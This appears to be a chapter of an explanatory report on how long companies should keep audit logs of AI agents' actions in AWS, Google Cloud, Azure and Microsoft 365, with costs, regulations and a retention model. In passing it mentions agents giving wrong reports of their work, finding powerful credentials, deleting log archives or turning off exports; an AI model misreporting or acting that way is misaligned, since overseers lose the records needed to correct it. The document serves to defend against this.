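BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a system. Suspected Chinese spies have installed it at US law firms, technology companies and other businesses. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers went undetected for 393 days on average. In many cases, the logs from the time of the first break-in had expired, and Mandiant's investigators struggled to work out how the attackers had got in.

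Mandiant reports that many organizations keep logs for only 90 days to save money, and some keep them for 360. Neither period is long enough to cover the first break-in in an average BRICKSTORM case, and a 400-day log would cover it with only a week to spare. Security software that monitors individual computers often keeps its alerts for 180 days or more, but typically keeps the detailed activity behind them for only 7 to 30 days. An investigator may therefore have an alert from four months ago but no record of what caused it.

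*M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the findings by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), describes organizations with 90-day logs as "completely blind" to how these attackers got in. That is probably too strong, because some attackers must have been caught sooner than average and other evidence sometimes survives. In several cases the attackers had removed BRICKSTORM from a system, but investigators found it in old backups. Attackers also used scripts to hide how they had got in, so longer logs would not always have revealed this.

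Most of the affected systems were network equipment and servers that run virtual machines, and their logs are separate from the default records of AWS or Microsoft. But the attackers also read employees' email in Microsoft 365. Purview records kept for one year would miss the first 28 days of an average intrusion, and records kept for 180 days would miss the first 213.

After one victim had begun an investigation, the attackers installed a copy of BRICKSTORM with a timer that kept it from contacting them until a date months in the future. As with the deletion rule in the invoice example, part of the retention window would pass before it did anything that someone might notice.

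A company that can't determine how far an intruder got may have to assume the worst and tell customers that their data could have been stolen, according to the executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

### Why the true delays are probably longer

Expired logs can make detection delays look shorter than they were. Suppose an intruder breaks in on 1 January and the company finds out on 28 October, 300 days later. If the company keeps its logs for 90 days, its oldest entries are from 30 July. Unless a backup or other evidence shows earlier activity, the investigator can trace the intrusion back only 90 days, and the case is recorded as a delay of 90 days or less.

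Mandiant counts from the first evidence of malicious activity, so its figures may be too low when the earliest logs have expired. The intrusions that matter most here, those that outlasted the logs, may therefore appear shorter than the retention period. The BRICKSTORM average shows that investigators can sometimes date an intrusion without the original logs, but nobody knows how often they fail.

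Breach statistics also leave out intrusions that nobody ever discovers. If a fifth of intrusions were never discovered and 19% of the rest were discovered after more than 90 days, a 90-day log would expire before anyone looked in about 35% of cases. The one-fifth figure is invented, and the real share is unknown both for breaches and for damage by AI agents.

### How agents differ from intruders

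People are likely to notice agents' mistakes sooner than break-ins, because intruders try to hide and most agents that make a mistake have no reason to. An agent may report what it has done, although its report can be wrong, as in the Wisp case. In most of the public cases, someone noticed the damage within hours, faster than in most of Mandiant's cases.

Nearly half of the organizations in Mandiant's 2025 cases learned of the intrusion from somebody else. An outsider, such as the police or a security company, warned 34% of them, and the attackers revealed themselves to another 14%, usually by demanding a ransom. If an AI agent gives a former contractor access to a folder or enters the wrong tax rate in a spreadsheet, there may be nobody outside the company who knows about it, and there is no attacker to reveal it.

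Security software also checks for signs of an intruder, such as a login from an unusual place. An agent normally uses valid credentials from the expected place to do the kind of work it was given, so these checks are unlikely to catch its mistakes.

The North Korean IT workers may be the closest comparison here. Companies hire them and give them accounts, so much of what they do looks like ordinary work, and they go unnoticed for a median of 122 days. The comparison is imperfect because the company doesn't know who these workers are, and they actively hide it. With an agent, the company knows who is doing the work but may not notice that some of it is wrong.

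Log expiry can also hinder an investigation of an agent's mistake more than an investigation of an intrusion. Intruders usually remain active, so when the oldest entries expire, the company still has a record of their recent activity. An agent may cause damage with a single change, and once that entry expires, the log contains nothing about the damage.

Agents' mistakes are therefore better treated as a mix of obvious and quiet ones. People notice the obvious ones long before any log expires, but the quiet ones might take as long to find as a spy or a fake employee. The table below assumes that quiet mistakes have a median discovery delay of 122 days and a σ of 1, and shows the share of all mistakes that would still be undiscovered at the end of each retention window.

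| Share of mistakes that are quiet | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days | 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 25% | 15% | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 31% | 17% | 7% | 6% |

A company whose agents mostly work on live websites might be near the top of the table, and one whose agents edit archives, permissions and accounts might be near the bottom. Nobody has published a measurement of the share of mistakes that are quiet. A company could estimate its own share by checking a random sample of its agents' changes while the log entries still exist and counting how many of the errors nobody had reported.

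## What does it cost to keep the records longer?

An AWS customer with 5 million management events a month can keep seven years of them for a few dollars a month. Data events cost much more, mostly because AWS charges to deliver them. In Microsoft 365, longer retention for 1,000 users can cost more than $100,000 a year, because Microsoft sells it through per-user licenses. A company can avoid most of that expense by copying the records to its own storage.

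The figures below are US list prices before tax and discounts. Prices vary by region and can change, so a company should check the provider's current price page before setting a budget.

### How export works

Each provider has its own way of copying records to storage that the customer controls:

- **AWS** uses a trail, which writes entries as compressed files to an S3 bucket, typically every few minutes. One trail can cover every region, and an organization trail can cover every account a company has.
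- **Google Cloud** uses a sink, which consists of a filter and a destination. Google Cloud compares each new entry with the filter and sends a copy of every match to a log bucket, to ordinary files in Cloud Storage, or to BigQuery. A sink set up for the whole organization can collect entries from all its projects.
- **Azure** uses a diagnostic setting, which sends the Activity Log to Log Analytics, to file storage or to a service that passes entries on to other programs.
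- **Microsoft 365** has the Office 365 Management Activity API. The customer runs a program that subscribes to certain types of record and regularly downloads new ones.

In the first three, the provider does the copying. In Microsoft 365, the copying stops if the customer's program stops, so someone has to monitor the program.

Where the logs are stored affects the price more than how long they are kept. Plain files are cheap to keep, but searching them requires a separate tool. Log services index the entries for fast searching and charge for loading the data.

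### AWS: a few dollars a month for management events

Suppose an AWS account records 5 million management events a month at 2 KB each, or about 10 GB of text. AWS says trail files typically expand to 5–10 times their size when unzipped, so the compressed files would take up 1 to 2 GB.

As of July 2026, AWS delivered the first copy of management events to S3 for free, and the customer paid only for storage. Wring's *aws s3 pricing guide* lists S3 Standard, the ordinary storage class, at $0.023 per GB per month in April 2026. After seven years, the account would hold 84 to 168 GB of files, which would cost $1.93 to $3.86 a month to store. Storage over the full seven years would cost $82 to $164 in total.

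The next table adds 300 million data events a month, also at 2 KB each. An account could reach that number if its applications constantly read and write small files.

| | 5 million management events | 300 million data events |
|---|---|---|
| Size before compression | 10 GB a month | 600 GB a month |
| Size after compression | 1–2 GB a month | 60–120 GB a month |
| Delivery of the first copy to S3 | Free | $300 a month |
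| Storage, keeping 90 days | $0.07–$0.14 a month | $4–$8 a month |
| Storage, keeping one year | $0.28–$0.55 a month | $17–$33 a month |
| Storage, keeping seven years | $1.93–$3.86 a month | $116–$232 a month |
| Second copy delivered by another trail | $100 a month | $300 a month |
| Delivery to CloudWatch instead | $7.50 a month | $450 a month |

The storage figures are for the point when the archive has reached its full length. Until then, the customer pays less.

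Logging data events costs much more than keeping the logs longer. AWS charges the $300 for delivery even if the customer deletes the files the next day. Extending the retention period from 90 days to a year adds at most $25 a month.

The company can also log fewer data events by limiting a trail to certain buckets or operations, such as deletions. If only 3 million of the 300 million events were deletions or overwrites, logging just those would cost $3 a month. An investigator could then see which files an agent had destroyed, but not which ones it had read beforehand.

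AWS also offers five-minute summaries of data events at $0.03 per 100,000 events analyzed. It adds this charge to the delivery charge, so the summaries don't reduce the bill.

### Duplicate copies

A second copy of management events costs $2.00 per 100,000, 20 times the price of data events. A company can easily buy one by accident, for example if its security team sets up an organization trail while an older trail is still running in one of the accounts. According to AWS's *Why did my CloudTrail cost and usage increase unexpectedly?*, a sudden rise in the bill usually comes from duplicate trails in the same region. Customers can check for duplicates by looking for a PaidEventsRecorded line in the bill.

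Agents can make this mistake more expensive. AWS's management events include many requests that only read a resource's settings. An agent that checks a server's status every ten seconds makes about 259,000 such requests in a 30-day month. A hundred such agents would add $518 a month to the cost of a duplicate trail, but almost nothing to the cost of storing the free copy.

If a company wants two copies, AWS recommends copying the files from one bucket to another instead of paying for a second trail. A trail that writes one file every five minutes in each of ten regions produces 86,400 files a month. S3 charges $0.005 per 1,000 files added, according to Toor of the storage company Cloudian, so copying them would cost about 43 cents a month plus storage. AWS's *Amazon S3* price page lists transfers between buckets in the same region as free, even when the buckets belong to different accounts.

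### CloudWatch and the closure of CloudTrail Lake

CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, can also store and search audit entries. AWS charges $0.25 per GB to deliver CloudTrail events to it and another $0.50 per GB to load them, so the 10 GB of management events in the example would cost $7.50 a month before storage. Delivering a searchable second copy to CloudWatch therefore costs far less than delivering a second set of files from a trail.

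For data events, however, CloudWatch charges by the size of the entries and a trail charges by the number of events, so CloudWatch is cheaper only if the average entry is smaller than about 1.3 KB.

AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change* recommends CloudWatch as the replacement for CloudTrail Lake, which closed to new customers on 31 May 2026. Existing customers can keep using Lake, but AWS will provide only critical bug fixes and security updates.

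Existing customers still have some decisions to make:

- **New accounts.** If a company set up Lake separately in each account, Lake will not collect events from accounts that the company adds later. If it set up Lake for the whole organization, Lake will include them.
- **Old records.** AWS will not move data from before 2023 to CloudWatch. A company that wants to leave Lake has to copy those records to S3 or keep searching them in Lake.
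- **Missing types of event.** CloudWatch does not accept CloudTrail's network activity events, and customers have to turn on collection separately in each region.

Existing customers pay $0.75 per GB for Lake, which includes the first year of storage, and can keep the data for up to ten years. The example account would cost $7.50 a month for management events alone, or $457.50 with data events included. A plan that includes seven years of storage starts at $2.50 per GB, and AWS recommends it only for customers who load more than 25 TB a month.

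### Archive storage can cost more than it saves

S3 has cheaper storage classes for files that people rarely open. The cheapest, Glacier Deep Archive, costs $0.00099 per GB per month according to Wring, about 1/23 the price of S3 Standard. But audit logs often consist of many small files, which these classes handle badly.

In the example, the 86,400 files of management events would average 12 to 25 KB. In two of its cheaper storage classes, Standard-Infrequent Access and Glacier Instant Retrieval, AWS bills any file smaller than 128 KB as if it were 128 KB. It would therefore bill one month's files as about 10.5 GB instead of 1 to 2 GB, which cancels out the benefit of compressing them.

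Deep Archive has no such minimum, but AWS adds 40 KB of index data to each file and charges for 8 KB of that at the Standard price. After seven years, the example archive would cost about $1.60 a month instead of $1.93 to $3.86. AWS also charges for each file moved into the archive. This would add 43 cents a month at the ordinary price for adding a file to S3, and the archive classes charge more per file, so the company could easily spend more on moving the files than it saves.

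Archive storage makes sense for data events because their files are larger. If the 300 million events were spread over the same number of files, storing seven years of them would cost roughly $6 to $11 a month in Deep Archive, compared with $116 to $232 in S3 Standard.

The company can't search files in Deep Archive until it restores them, which can take hours, and it has to pay for both the retrieval and a temporary copy in S3 Standard. It therefore makes sense to keep recent files in S3 Standard and archive only the older ones. Deep Archive also has a minimum storage charge of 180 days, but this doesn't prevent anyone from deleting files sooner. If an agent deletes a file on day 10, AWS still charges for the remaining 170 days.

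### What a search costs

Customers can search trail files in S3 with Athena, an AWS service that runs database queries on stored files. Athena is priced separately, but CloudTrail Lake's price of $0.005 per GB searched gives a rough idea of the cost. At that price, searching all seven years of management events would cost less than a dollar, and searching the data events for the same period would cost $25 to $50.

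Most searches would cost less, because a trail sorts its files by account, region and date. An investigator who knows that a file disappeared in March can search only that month. When people notice damage late, they are less likely to know when it happened, so they may have to search everything, perhaps several times.

A company that has never used Athena must also set it up before it can search the records. If it waits until an incident to do so, the setup delays tracing further.

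### Google Cloud: a log bucket can be cheaper than files

Google Cloud already keeps management events for 400 days for free, so a company needs to export them only if it wants to keep them longer or have a copy elsewhere. Google Cloud doesn't charge for routing entries through a sink, but it does charge for storing them at the destination, even if they are copies of entries it stores for free in the _Required bucket.

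The table uses the same volumes as the AWS example. Log buckets cost $0.50 per GiB after the first 50 GiB a month, plus $0.01 per GiB for each month the logs are kept after the first. For Cloud Storage, the table uses an assumed price of $0.02 per GB per month. For BigQuery, it uses the same assumed price for the first three months and $0.01 after that, and leaves out the cost of loading and searching data. A company should replace these assumed prices with the current ones for its region.

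| Destination | Management events, keeping 1 year | Management events, keeping 7 years | With data events, keeping 1 year | With data events, keeping 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log bucket | $1.10 a month | $8.30 a month | $347 a month | $786 a month |
| Cloud Storage | $2.40 a month | $16.80 a month | $146 a month | $1,025 a month |
| BigQuery, storage only | $1.50 a month | $8.70 a month | $92 a month | $531 a month |

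For management events alone, the log bucket is the cheapest of the three, because 10 GiB a month fits within the free allowance. For larger volumes, Cloud Storage is cheaper at first because it has no loading charge. But the log bucket has a lower monthly price, so it becomes the cheaper of the two for entries kept longer than about four years.

These figures assume that the files in Cloud Storage stay uncompressed. If the company compressed them as much as AWS compresses its trail files, the $1,025 would fall to between $102 and $205. Someone would have to build and maintain the compression process.

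A company that wants BigQuery only for searching its audit log may not need it. BigQuery lets people search logs with SQL, the standard language for database queries, but customers can also run SQL queries on a log bucket after upgrading it. Google Cloud charges for neither the upgrade nor the queries.

Google Cloud charges for an entry in every log bucket that receives it, so a company that sends Data Access entries to a second bucket pays for them twice unless it excludes them from the _Default bucket. If the company only wants to keep the entries longer, it can avoid the second charge by raising the retention period of _Default.

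The free allowance also applies to each project separately. A company with 13 projects that each stored 47 GiB a month would pay nothing to load the data. If it used a sink to send the same 611 GiB to a central log bucket in one project, it would get only one allowance and pay about $280 a month. The central copy is easier to search and harder for an agent in one of the projects to damage, so the company may still decide it is worth the money.

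### Azure

The cost of keeping Azure's Activity Log longer depends on where the customer sends it. Microsoft charges for its log service by volume, with several plans that differ in price and search features. File storage has no such loading fee, so it would cost a similar amount to Cloud Storage in the Google example.

Many companies also use Microsoft Sentinel, which gathers security logs and looks for signs of an attack. According to Microsoft's *Modern cloud-native SIEM and intelligent security analytics*, Sentinel includes 90 days of log storage on its main plan and can keep data for up to 12 years. Searching the long-term store costs extra, and the charge depends on how much data the search covers. Before paying for a separate archive, a company should check whether its security team already keeps the Activity Log in Sentinel.

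### Microsoft 365: licenses for 1,000 users

Microsoft 365 charges for longer retention per user, however many records each one generates. Covering an agent's account that generates 10,000 records a day costs the same as covering a user who generates ten.

As of November 2026, Microsoft listed the Purview Suite, an E3 add-on that includes Audit (Premium), at $12 per user per month. Microsoft lists E5 at $60. E3 costs $39, according to *Microsoft Purview Audit licensing in 2026* (2026), a guide by the software licensing consultancy Redress Compliance. Moving a user from E3 to E5 therefore costs another $21 a month.

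Microsoft also sells a narrower add-on called E5 eDiscovery and Audit. Redress Compliance reports that Microsoft doesn't publish a price for it, but the reseller Connection listed it at $6.58 a month in August 2026. Secureframe's *10-Year Audit Log Retention Add On* gives the ten-year add-on's list price as $2.00 per user per month, and Connection charges slightly less.

The table shows the extra annual cost for a company with 1,000 users on E3.

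| Option | Calculation | Extra cost per year | Longest retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit (Standard) for everyone | Included in E3 | $0 | 180 days |
| E5 for everyone | 1,000 × $21 × 12 | $252,000 | 1 year |
| Purview Suite for everyone | 1,000 × $12 × 12 | $144,000 | 1 year |
| E5 eDiscovery and Audit for everyone | 1,000 × $6.58 × 12 | $78,960 | 1 year |
| Purview Suite and ten-year add-on for everyone | 1,000 × $14 × 12 | $168,000 | 10 years |
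| Purview Suite for 100 users | 100 × $12 × 12 | $14,400 | 1 year for those users |
| Purview Suite and ten-year add-on for 100 users | 100 × $14 × 12 | $16,800 | 10 years for those users |

Extending retention from one year to ten adds $2 per user per month, while extending it from 180 days to one year costs at least three times as much. The licenses also include other features, so a company that already wants those can treat the extra retention as nearly free. This is especially true of E5, which includes security products and a phone system.

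Few companies need to buy Premium for every employee. Redress Compliance reports that between 5% and 20% of its clients' employees needed it, mainly administrators and staff in finance, legal and executive roles. A company worried about agents would instead start with the accounts its agents use. If agents used 50 employees' accounts, the Purview Suite would cost $7,200 a year, and the company would have to buy it before the agents started work.

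Redress Compliance also argues that 180 days is enough for most companies, because almost all the investigations it reviewed needed no older records. This evidence is useful but has two weaknesses. Investigators at companies that kept records for only 180 days could not have used older ones, even if they needed them. The consultancy also earns money by reducing its clients' Microsoft bills, in some cases taking a share of the savings. Its finding may still be right for ordinary investigations, but it doesn't show how many slow failures went uninvestigated.

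### Pay-as-you-go audit does not buy longer retention

Microsoft also sells audit logging by the record, but this serves a different need from the licenses. As of 1 December 2026, Microsoft charged $15 per million records for logging the use of AI applications made by other companies, and kept those records for 180 days. Microsoft 365 Copilot is exempt from the charge, according to Microsoft's *purview billing models*.

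Suppose 1,000 employees each have 50 exchanges a day with an outside chatbot on 20 working days a month. Microsoft says a record typically covers a prompt and its response, so the company would generate a million records a month and pay $15 for them. The records would still expire at the same time as most others in Audit (Standard).

The community guide for financial firms, on its page for Control 3.1, *Copilot Interaction Audit Logging (Purview Unified Audit Log)*, gives a price of $0.01 per event and presents the service as a way to keep records for years without E5 licenses. At that price, a million records would cost $10,000, or 667 times the $15 Microsoft charges. Microsoft's price page doesn't mention longer retention, and its announcement of the service, *New Purview pricing options for protecting AI apps and agents* (RudraMitra, 2025), gives the same price and the same 180-day retention.

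The guide is therefore almost certainly wrong about both the price and the retention period. The wrong price might only deter a company from buying a service it could afford. The mistake about retention is more serious, because a company that relied on it might not buy licenses or set up an export, and then find out after 180 days that its records had expired.

### Exporting Microsoft 365 records

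The Management Activity API works with Audit (Standard), so a company can export records for all 1,000 users without buying Premium licenses. If those users generated 5 million records a month at 2 KB each, the files would be the same size as the management events in the AWS example. Storing seven years of them in S3 would cost $2 to $4 a month with similar compression.

Labor is the main cost of the export. Suppose it takes 40 hours to build and test and four hours a month to maintain, at $100 an hour. The company would spend $8,800 in the first year and $4,800 in each later year. That is far less than the $78,960 for buying everyone the cheapest add-on, but the savings are much smaller compared with the $14,400 for covering 100 users. For a small company that wants to cover ten accounts, the licenses would be cheaper, since the Purview Suite would cost $1,440 a year.

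Redress Compliance points out that many companies already copy these records into Sentinel or a similar tool. If that tool keeps them for at least a year, Premium mostly adds easier searching and faster downloads.

An export can miss the records that matter most for agents. The Management Activity API puts Copilot exchanges in a general category, separate from those for email and SharePoint. A program that subscribes only to the general category would save an employee's exchange with an agent, but not the agent's changes to SharePoint files. According to the community guide, Sentinel's ready-made connector may also omit some records from Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for building agents) and Agent 365. A company can test its export by having an agent edit a file, then checking the exported copy for records of both the exchange and the edit.

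### Where the money goes

The table shows what an invented company would spend in the seventh year of keeping its logs. The company has 1,000 Microsoft 365 users on E3 and the AWS account from the earlier example. Staff time is again assumed to cost $100 an hour.

| Expense | Cost in year seven |
|---|---|
| Storing AWS management events | $22–$43 |
| Storing exported Microsoft 365 records | $22–$43 |
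| A duplicate trail for management events | $1,200 |
| Delivering all data events | $3,600 |
| Storing all data events in S3 Standard | $1,300–$2,600 |
| Ten searches of the whole archive | $250–$500 |
| Maintaining the Microsoft 365 export | $4,800 |
| Purview Suite for everyone, instead of the export | $144,000 |

If the company keeps only management events and exported Microsoft 365 records, storage costs less than $100 a year. Staff time costs about 50 times as much. If the company also logs every data event, AWS's charges are about as high as the cost of staff time.

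The price of storage is therefore a poor reason to let management events expire after 90 days. All seven years of AWS files in the example cost at most $164, which is less than two hours of an engineer's time, so the log pays for itself if it saves an engineer two hours of searching through settings once in those seven years. Logging data events is harder to justify, because delivery alone costs $25,200 over the same period. A company might reasonably log them only for buckets whose contents it could not replace.

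### Protecting the exported files from the agent

An export helps only if the agent can't delete it. An agent told to cut storage costs could delete a seven-year archive because nobody has opened it. S3 doesn't charge for delete requests, so the bill would go down and no unexpected charge would alert anyone.

The simplest protection is to store the files in a separate account where the agent has no permissions. A trail in one AWS account can deliver files to a bucket in another, and AWS charges nothing extra to deliver the first copy of management events this way. The company has to manage one more account and make sure no agent gets credentials for it. The PocketOS case showed that separation fails if someone leaves powerful credentials where an agent can find them.

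Write-once storage gives stronger protection. The customer sets a period during which nobody can change or delete a file. AWS's version, Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, accounts with a special permission can still remove the lock. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's owner, can delete the locked version of a file or shorten the period. A lifecycle rule like the one in the invoice example can't permanently delete the locked version either. Cloud Storage and Azure's file storage have similar features.

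The main drawback of a lock is that the company can't shorten it later. If it locks one month of data events for seven years in S3 Standard, it has to pay $116 to $232 to store those files, even if it decides the next day that it doesn't need them. For one month of management events, the total is less than $4. The company can extend a lock, so it is safer to start with a short period. It should also check that the log contains no personal data that it might have to delete before the lock ends.

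An agent can still turn off the export when the files are locked. An organization trail helps because people and agents working in an ordinary member account can't stop or delete it. A company that switches to one can avoid paying $2.00 per 100,000 events for duplicates by removing its old trails once the new one works.

Log services have protections of their own. AWS says CloudWatch makes CloudTrail data immutable and protects it from deletion, but only if CloudTrail sends the events directly, not through a trail. When someone shortens a log bucket's retention period in Google Cloud, the service hides the expired entries for seven days before deleting them, and lengthening the period again during that week restores them. If an agent cut the retention of the _Default bucket to one day, a company that checked the setting every Monday could still recover the entries, while one that checked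 monthly probably could not.

Even compliance mode does not protect files if the company closes the AWS account that holds them. A company can keep another copy of its most important records in an account under different administrators, or with a different provider. For the management events in the example, a second copy within AWS would cost about 43 cents a month to make and, after seven years, another $2 to $4 a month to store.

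## How long should records of agent actions be kept?

A company that relies on its annual audit to catch unnoticed mistakes should keep records of its agents' changes for about 470 days. The rules most likely to apply require only six months or a year, and several cover only certain systems. Management events cost little to store, so the main reasons to delete them sooner are privacy, lawsuits and the sensitive material they can contain.

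### What the rules require

| Rule | Who must follow it | Minimum period | Does it cover an agent's actions in a cloud account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-26-14, which replaced M-21-31 | Most federal agencies | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 1 year | Yes |
| PCI DSS | Organizations that handle payment card data | 1 year, with the last 3 months immediately available | Only in systems that fall under the card rules |
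| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US securities brokers and dealers | 3 or 6 years for most listed records | Only changes to those records |
| EU AI Act | Developers and users of high-risk AI systems | 6 months, starting in December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if the agent is part of a high-risk system |
| HIPAA | US healthcare organizations and their contractors | None stated for access logs | Yes, in systems with patient data, but with no stated period |

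### US federal agencies: from 30 months to 12

Until May 2026, US federal agencies had to keep most logs for 30 months. *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), a White House memorandum known as M-21-31, required them to keep these logs in active storage for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18. This applied to AWS's CloudTrail, Azure's Activity Log and the Microsoft 365 audit log. For Google Cloud, the total was 24 months.

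*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded that memorandum on 22 May 2026. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Staff can use searchable logs at once, but may have to restore retrievable logs from an archive first.

The new rule covers an agency's own systems and those that contractors run for it. It exempts national security systems and some defense and intelligence systems. The logs must show which identity performed an operation and which items it accessed, changed or destroyed. An agency that used AWS's default settings would fail to meet the rule in two ways, because those settings don't record file deletions and keep records of other events for only 90 days.

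The memorandum is inconsistent about how long records must stay searchable. Its baseline is six months, but the "Advanced" level that agencies must reach by mid-2027 requires only three. An agency that plans for six months meets both requirements.

Vought justified the change by arguing that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. That is a serious objection to the old rule, which also covered records of network traffic, web browsing and email filtering, but a weaker one to keeping management events, which take up little space. However, a one-year log would miss part of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, while the old rule would have covered all of it.

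Agencies also need legal authority to destroy records. The US National Archives (NARA) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 3.2, Information Systems Security Records* (2024) that this authority comes only from an approved records schedule, not from a White House memorandum. NARA's *General Records Schedule 3.2* sets a 30-month retention period for cybersecurity event logs, but defines them as the logs that M-21-31 required. Because that memorandum is no longer in force, an agency should check which schedule applies before it deletes anything at 12 months. Cloud.gov, a government cloud platform, has already adopted the new periods of six and 12 months in its *Retention policy*.

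### Payment cards and securities firms

PCI DSS is a security standard that the payment card industry imposes on businesses through contracts. Version 4.0.1, as reproduced in WithPCI's *Retain audit log history for at least 12 months*, requires businesses to keep audit logs for a year and have at least the last three months ready for analysis. AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model* applies this to every AWS account in the cardholder data environment, the part of a company's systems that handles card data. The standard therefore requires a company to keep the record for a year if an agent changes a server there, but not if an agent tidies up a marketing archive in an unconnected account.

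The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets much longer periods, but for business records rather than cloud logs. Rule 17a-4 (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) requires firms to keep some records for six years and others, including business communications, for three. An agent's email to a client about a trade would probably count as a business communication.

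Firms that store these records electronically can either use write-once storage or keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion that allows them to re-create the original. If they choose the audit trail, they must keep it for as long as the record itself. For example, if an agent altered a record that must be kept for six years, the firm would need to keep the history of that change for the full period. The same agent could delete an unused test server without creating a record the rule covers.

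The rule calls for the identity of "the individual" who made a change, where applicable. It doesn't mention AI agents, so a firm would be wise to record both the agent's account and the person responsible for it.

### The EU AI Act: six months, but not yet

The EU's AI Act requires logs for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these systems must be able to record events automatically. The company that develops the system and the organization that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

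The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. Under the text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

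Most agents that manage cloud accounts probably do not count as high-risk. For those that do, the duty applies to the logs that the AI system itself generates, which are closer to an agent transcript than to AWS's or Google Cloud's audit log. A coding tool's default of keeping transcripts for 30 days would be far too short for a high-risk system.

Microsoft's 180-day default would also be slightly too short for these logs, because six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. The Act also sets a ten-year period for technical documentation, but it does not apply to logs.

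### HIPAA does not clearly require six years

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires healthcare organizations to keep certain documents for six years. In eCFR's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* (2003), this period applies to written policies and to records of any "action, activity, or assessment" that the security rules require an organization to document. The regulation does not list access logs, although many guides state that the six-year requirement covers them.

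Aptible's *HIPAA Audit Log Retention Requirements* quotes a separate provision that requires organizations to record and examine activity in systems with electronic patient data. The provision covers an agent's activity but sets no retention period.

The argument for six years depends on whether an audit log entry records an "activity" that the organization has to document. The compliance firm Schellman thinks this reading is possible, but notes that a 2017 government newsletter about audit logs didn't mention a retention period. In *HIPAA Records Retention*, the health lawyer Meenakshi Datta includes audit logs among the records that organizations must keep for six years if their own policies require those records. LDM Law's *How long must audit logs be retained* (2023) concludes that the rule is unclear.

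Keeping these records for six years is therefore cautious but not explicitly required. A hospital that chooses a shorter period should write down its reasons, and the six-year rule would then apply to that document.

### Working out a period

A company can start by listing the kinds of damage its agents could do and the first check that would reveal each one. For each kind,

period needed = delay before damage + longest wait for the check + time the check takes + tracing delay.

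The first three terms add up to the longest discovery delay the company expects. The wait has to be the longest possible, because an agent might make its mistake the day after a check. If the company keeps older logs in an archive, the tracing delay should include the time to restore them.

Suppose a company's agents can change its AWS account and edit files in SharePoint. All figures in the table are in days.

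| Damage | First check that would reveal it | Delay before damage | Longest wait | Time the check takes | Tracing delay | Period needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A live database disappears | Customers complain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A rule deletes invoices after 60 days | Quarterly accounts | 60 | 92 | 20 | 14 | 186 |
| A former contractor regains access to payroll files | Annual audit | 0 | 365 | 90 | 14 | 469 |
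| A clause disappears from a three-year contract | Contract renewal | 0 | 1,096 | 0 | 14 | 1,110 |

A one-year log doesn't cover an annual audit, as the audit row shows. An agent might restore the contractor's access in the first week of January, and the auditors might not finish until the end of March the following year. Even Google Cloud's 400-day record would expire 69 days too soon.

The slowest check in the table would require a log of just over three years. To decide whether that is worth paying for, the company can compare the cost of each extra year with the loss it would probably avoid. An extra year pays for itself if

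N × p × L > C.

N is the number of quiet mistakes per year, p is the share of them that the company would investigate during the extra year of retention, L is the added cost of an incident with no record, and C is the yearly cost of the extra storage.

Suppose the company has one quiet mistake a year. Without the log, an engineer spends 100 hours at $100 an hour checking everything the agent might have touched, so L is $10,000. In the table, p comes from the earlier model of quiet mistakes, assuming someone searches the log on the day the mistake is discovered. The storage costs come from the earlier AWS example and exclude the delivery charge for data events.

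| Extension | Share of quiet mistakes (p) | Expected saving per year | Storing management events | Storing data events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 90 days to 1 year | 48% | $4,800 | $2–$5 | $150–$300 |
| From 1 year to 2 | 10% | $1,000 | $3–$7 | $200–$400 |
| From 2 years to 3 | 2.3% | $230 | $3–$7 | $200–$400 |
| From 6 years to 7 | 0.08% | $8 | $3–$7 | $200–$400 |

The company should keep management events and exported SharePoint records for the full 1,110 days. The SharePoint records cost about as much to store as the management events and would show who edited the contract. For data events, the second year is worth the money and the third roughly breaks even, so two years is a sensible limit.

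These results depend on invented inputs, and the model is least reliable for the longest delays. The estimated saving is also too high for incidents that the missing record would not have explained. But the conclusion about management events holds even if the inputs are far off, because an extra year of storage costs $7 and pays for itself if it has just a 0.07% chance of avoiding a $10,000 search.

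### The case for deleting records sooner

The calculation leaves out the risks of holding the records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization may not keep personal data in identifiable form longer than a particular purpose requires, but the regulation sets no general limit in days. Audit entries often contain names and network addresses, and when an agent works through an employee's account, its entries carry that employee's name. Keeping those entries for seven years can therefore look like long-term surveillance of the employee.

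A company can more easily defend how long it keeps personal data if it bases the period on a specific check, because it can then explain why it needs 469 days and not 2,000. The possibility of needing the data one day is a weak reason to keep it. If the company starts reviewing permissions every quarter, it should recalculate the period, since it may no longer have a reason to keep those records for so long.

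Old records can also hurt a company in court. In a US lawsuit, the other side can generally demand any relevant records the company still has. A transcript might show that an employee told an agent to skip a safety check, or that the agent warned about a problem and nobody responded. But a log might also clear the company by showing that a supplier's software made the change. Companies can't know in advance whether their records will help or hurt them, and they generally have to suspend routine deletion once they expect a lawsuit. The safest approach is to set a deletion schedule before anything goes wrong and follow it consistently.

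The biggest concern with keeping agent records is what they contain. An audit entry might show that an agent opened a file, while the transcript might include the file's text, including any passwords or medical details. Someone who stole a three-year archive of transcripts could learn more from it than from many of the systems the agent worked on.

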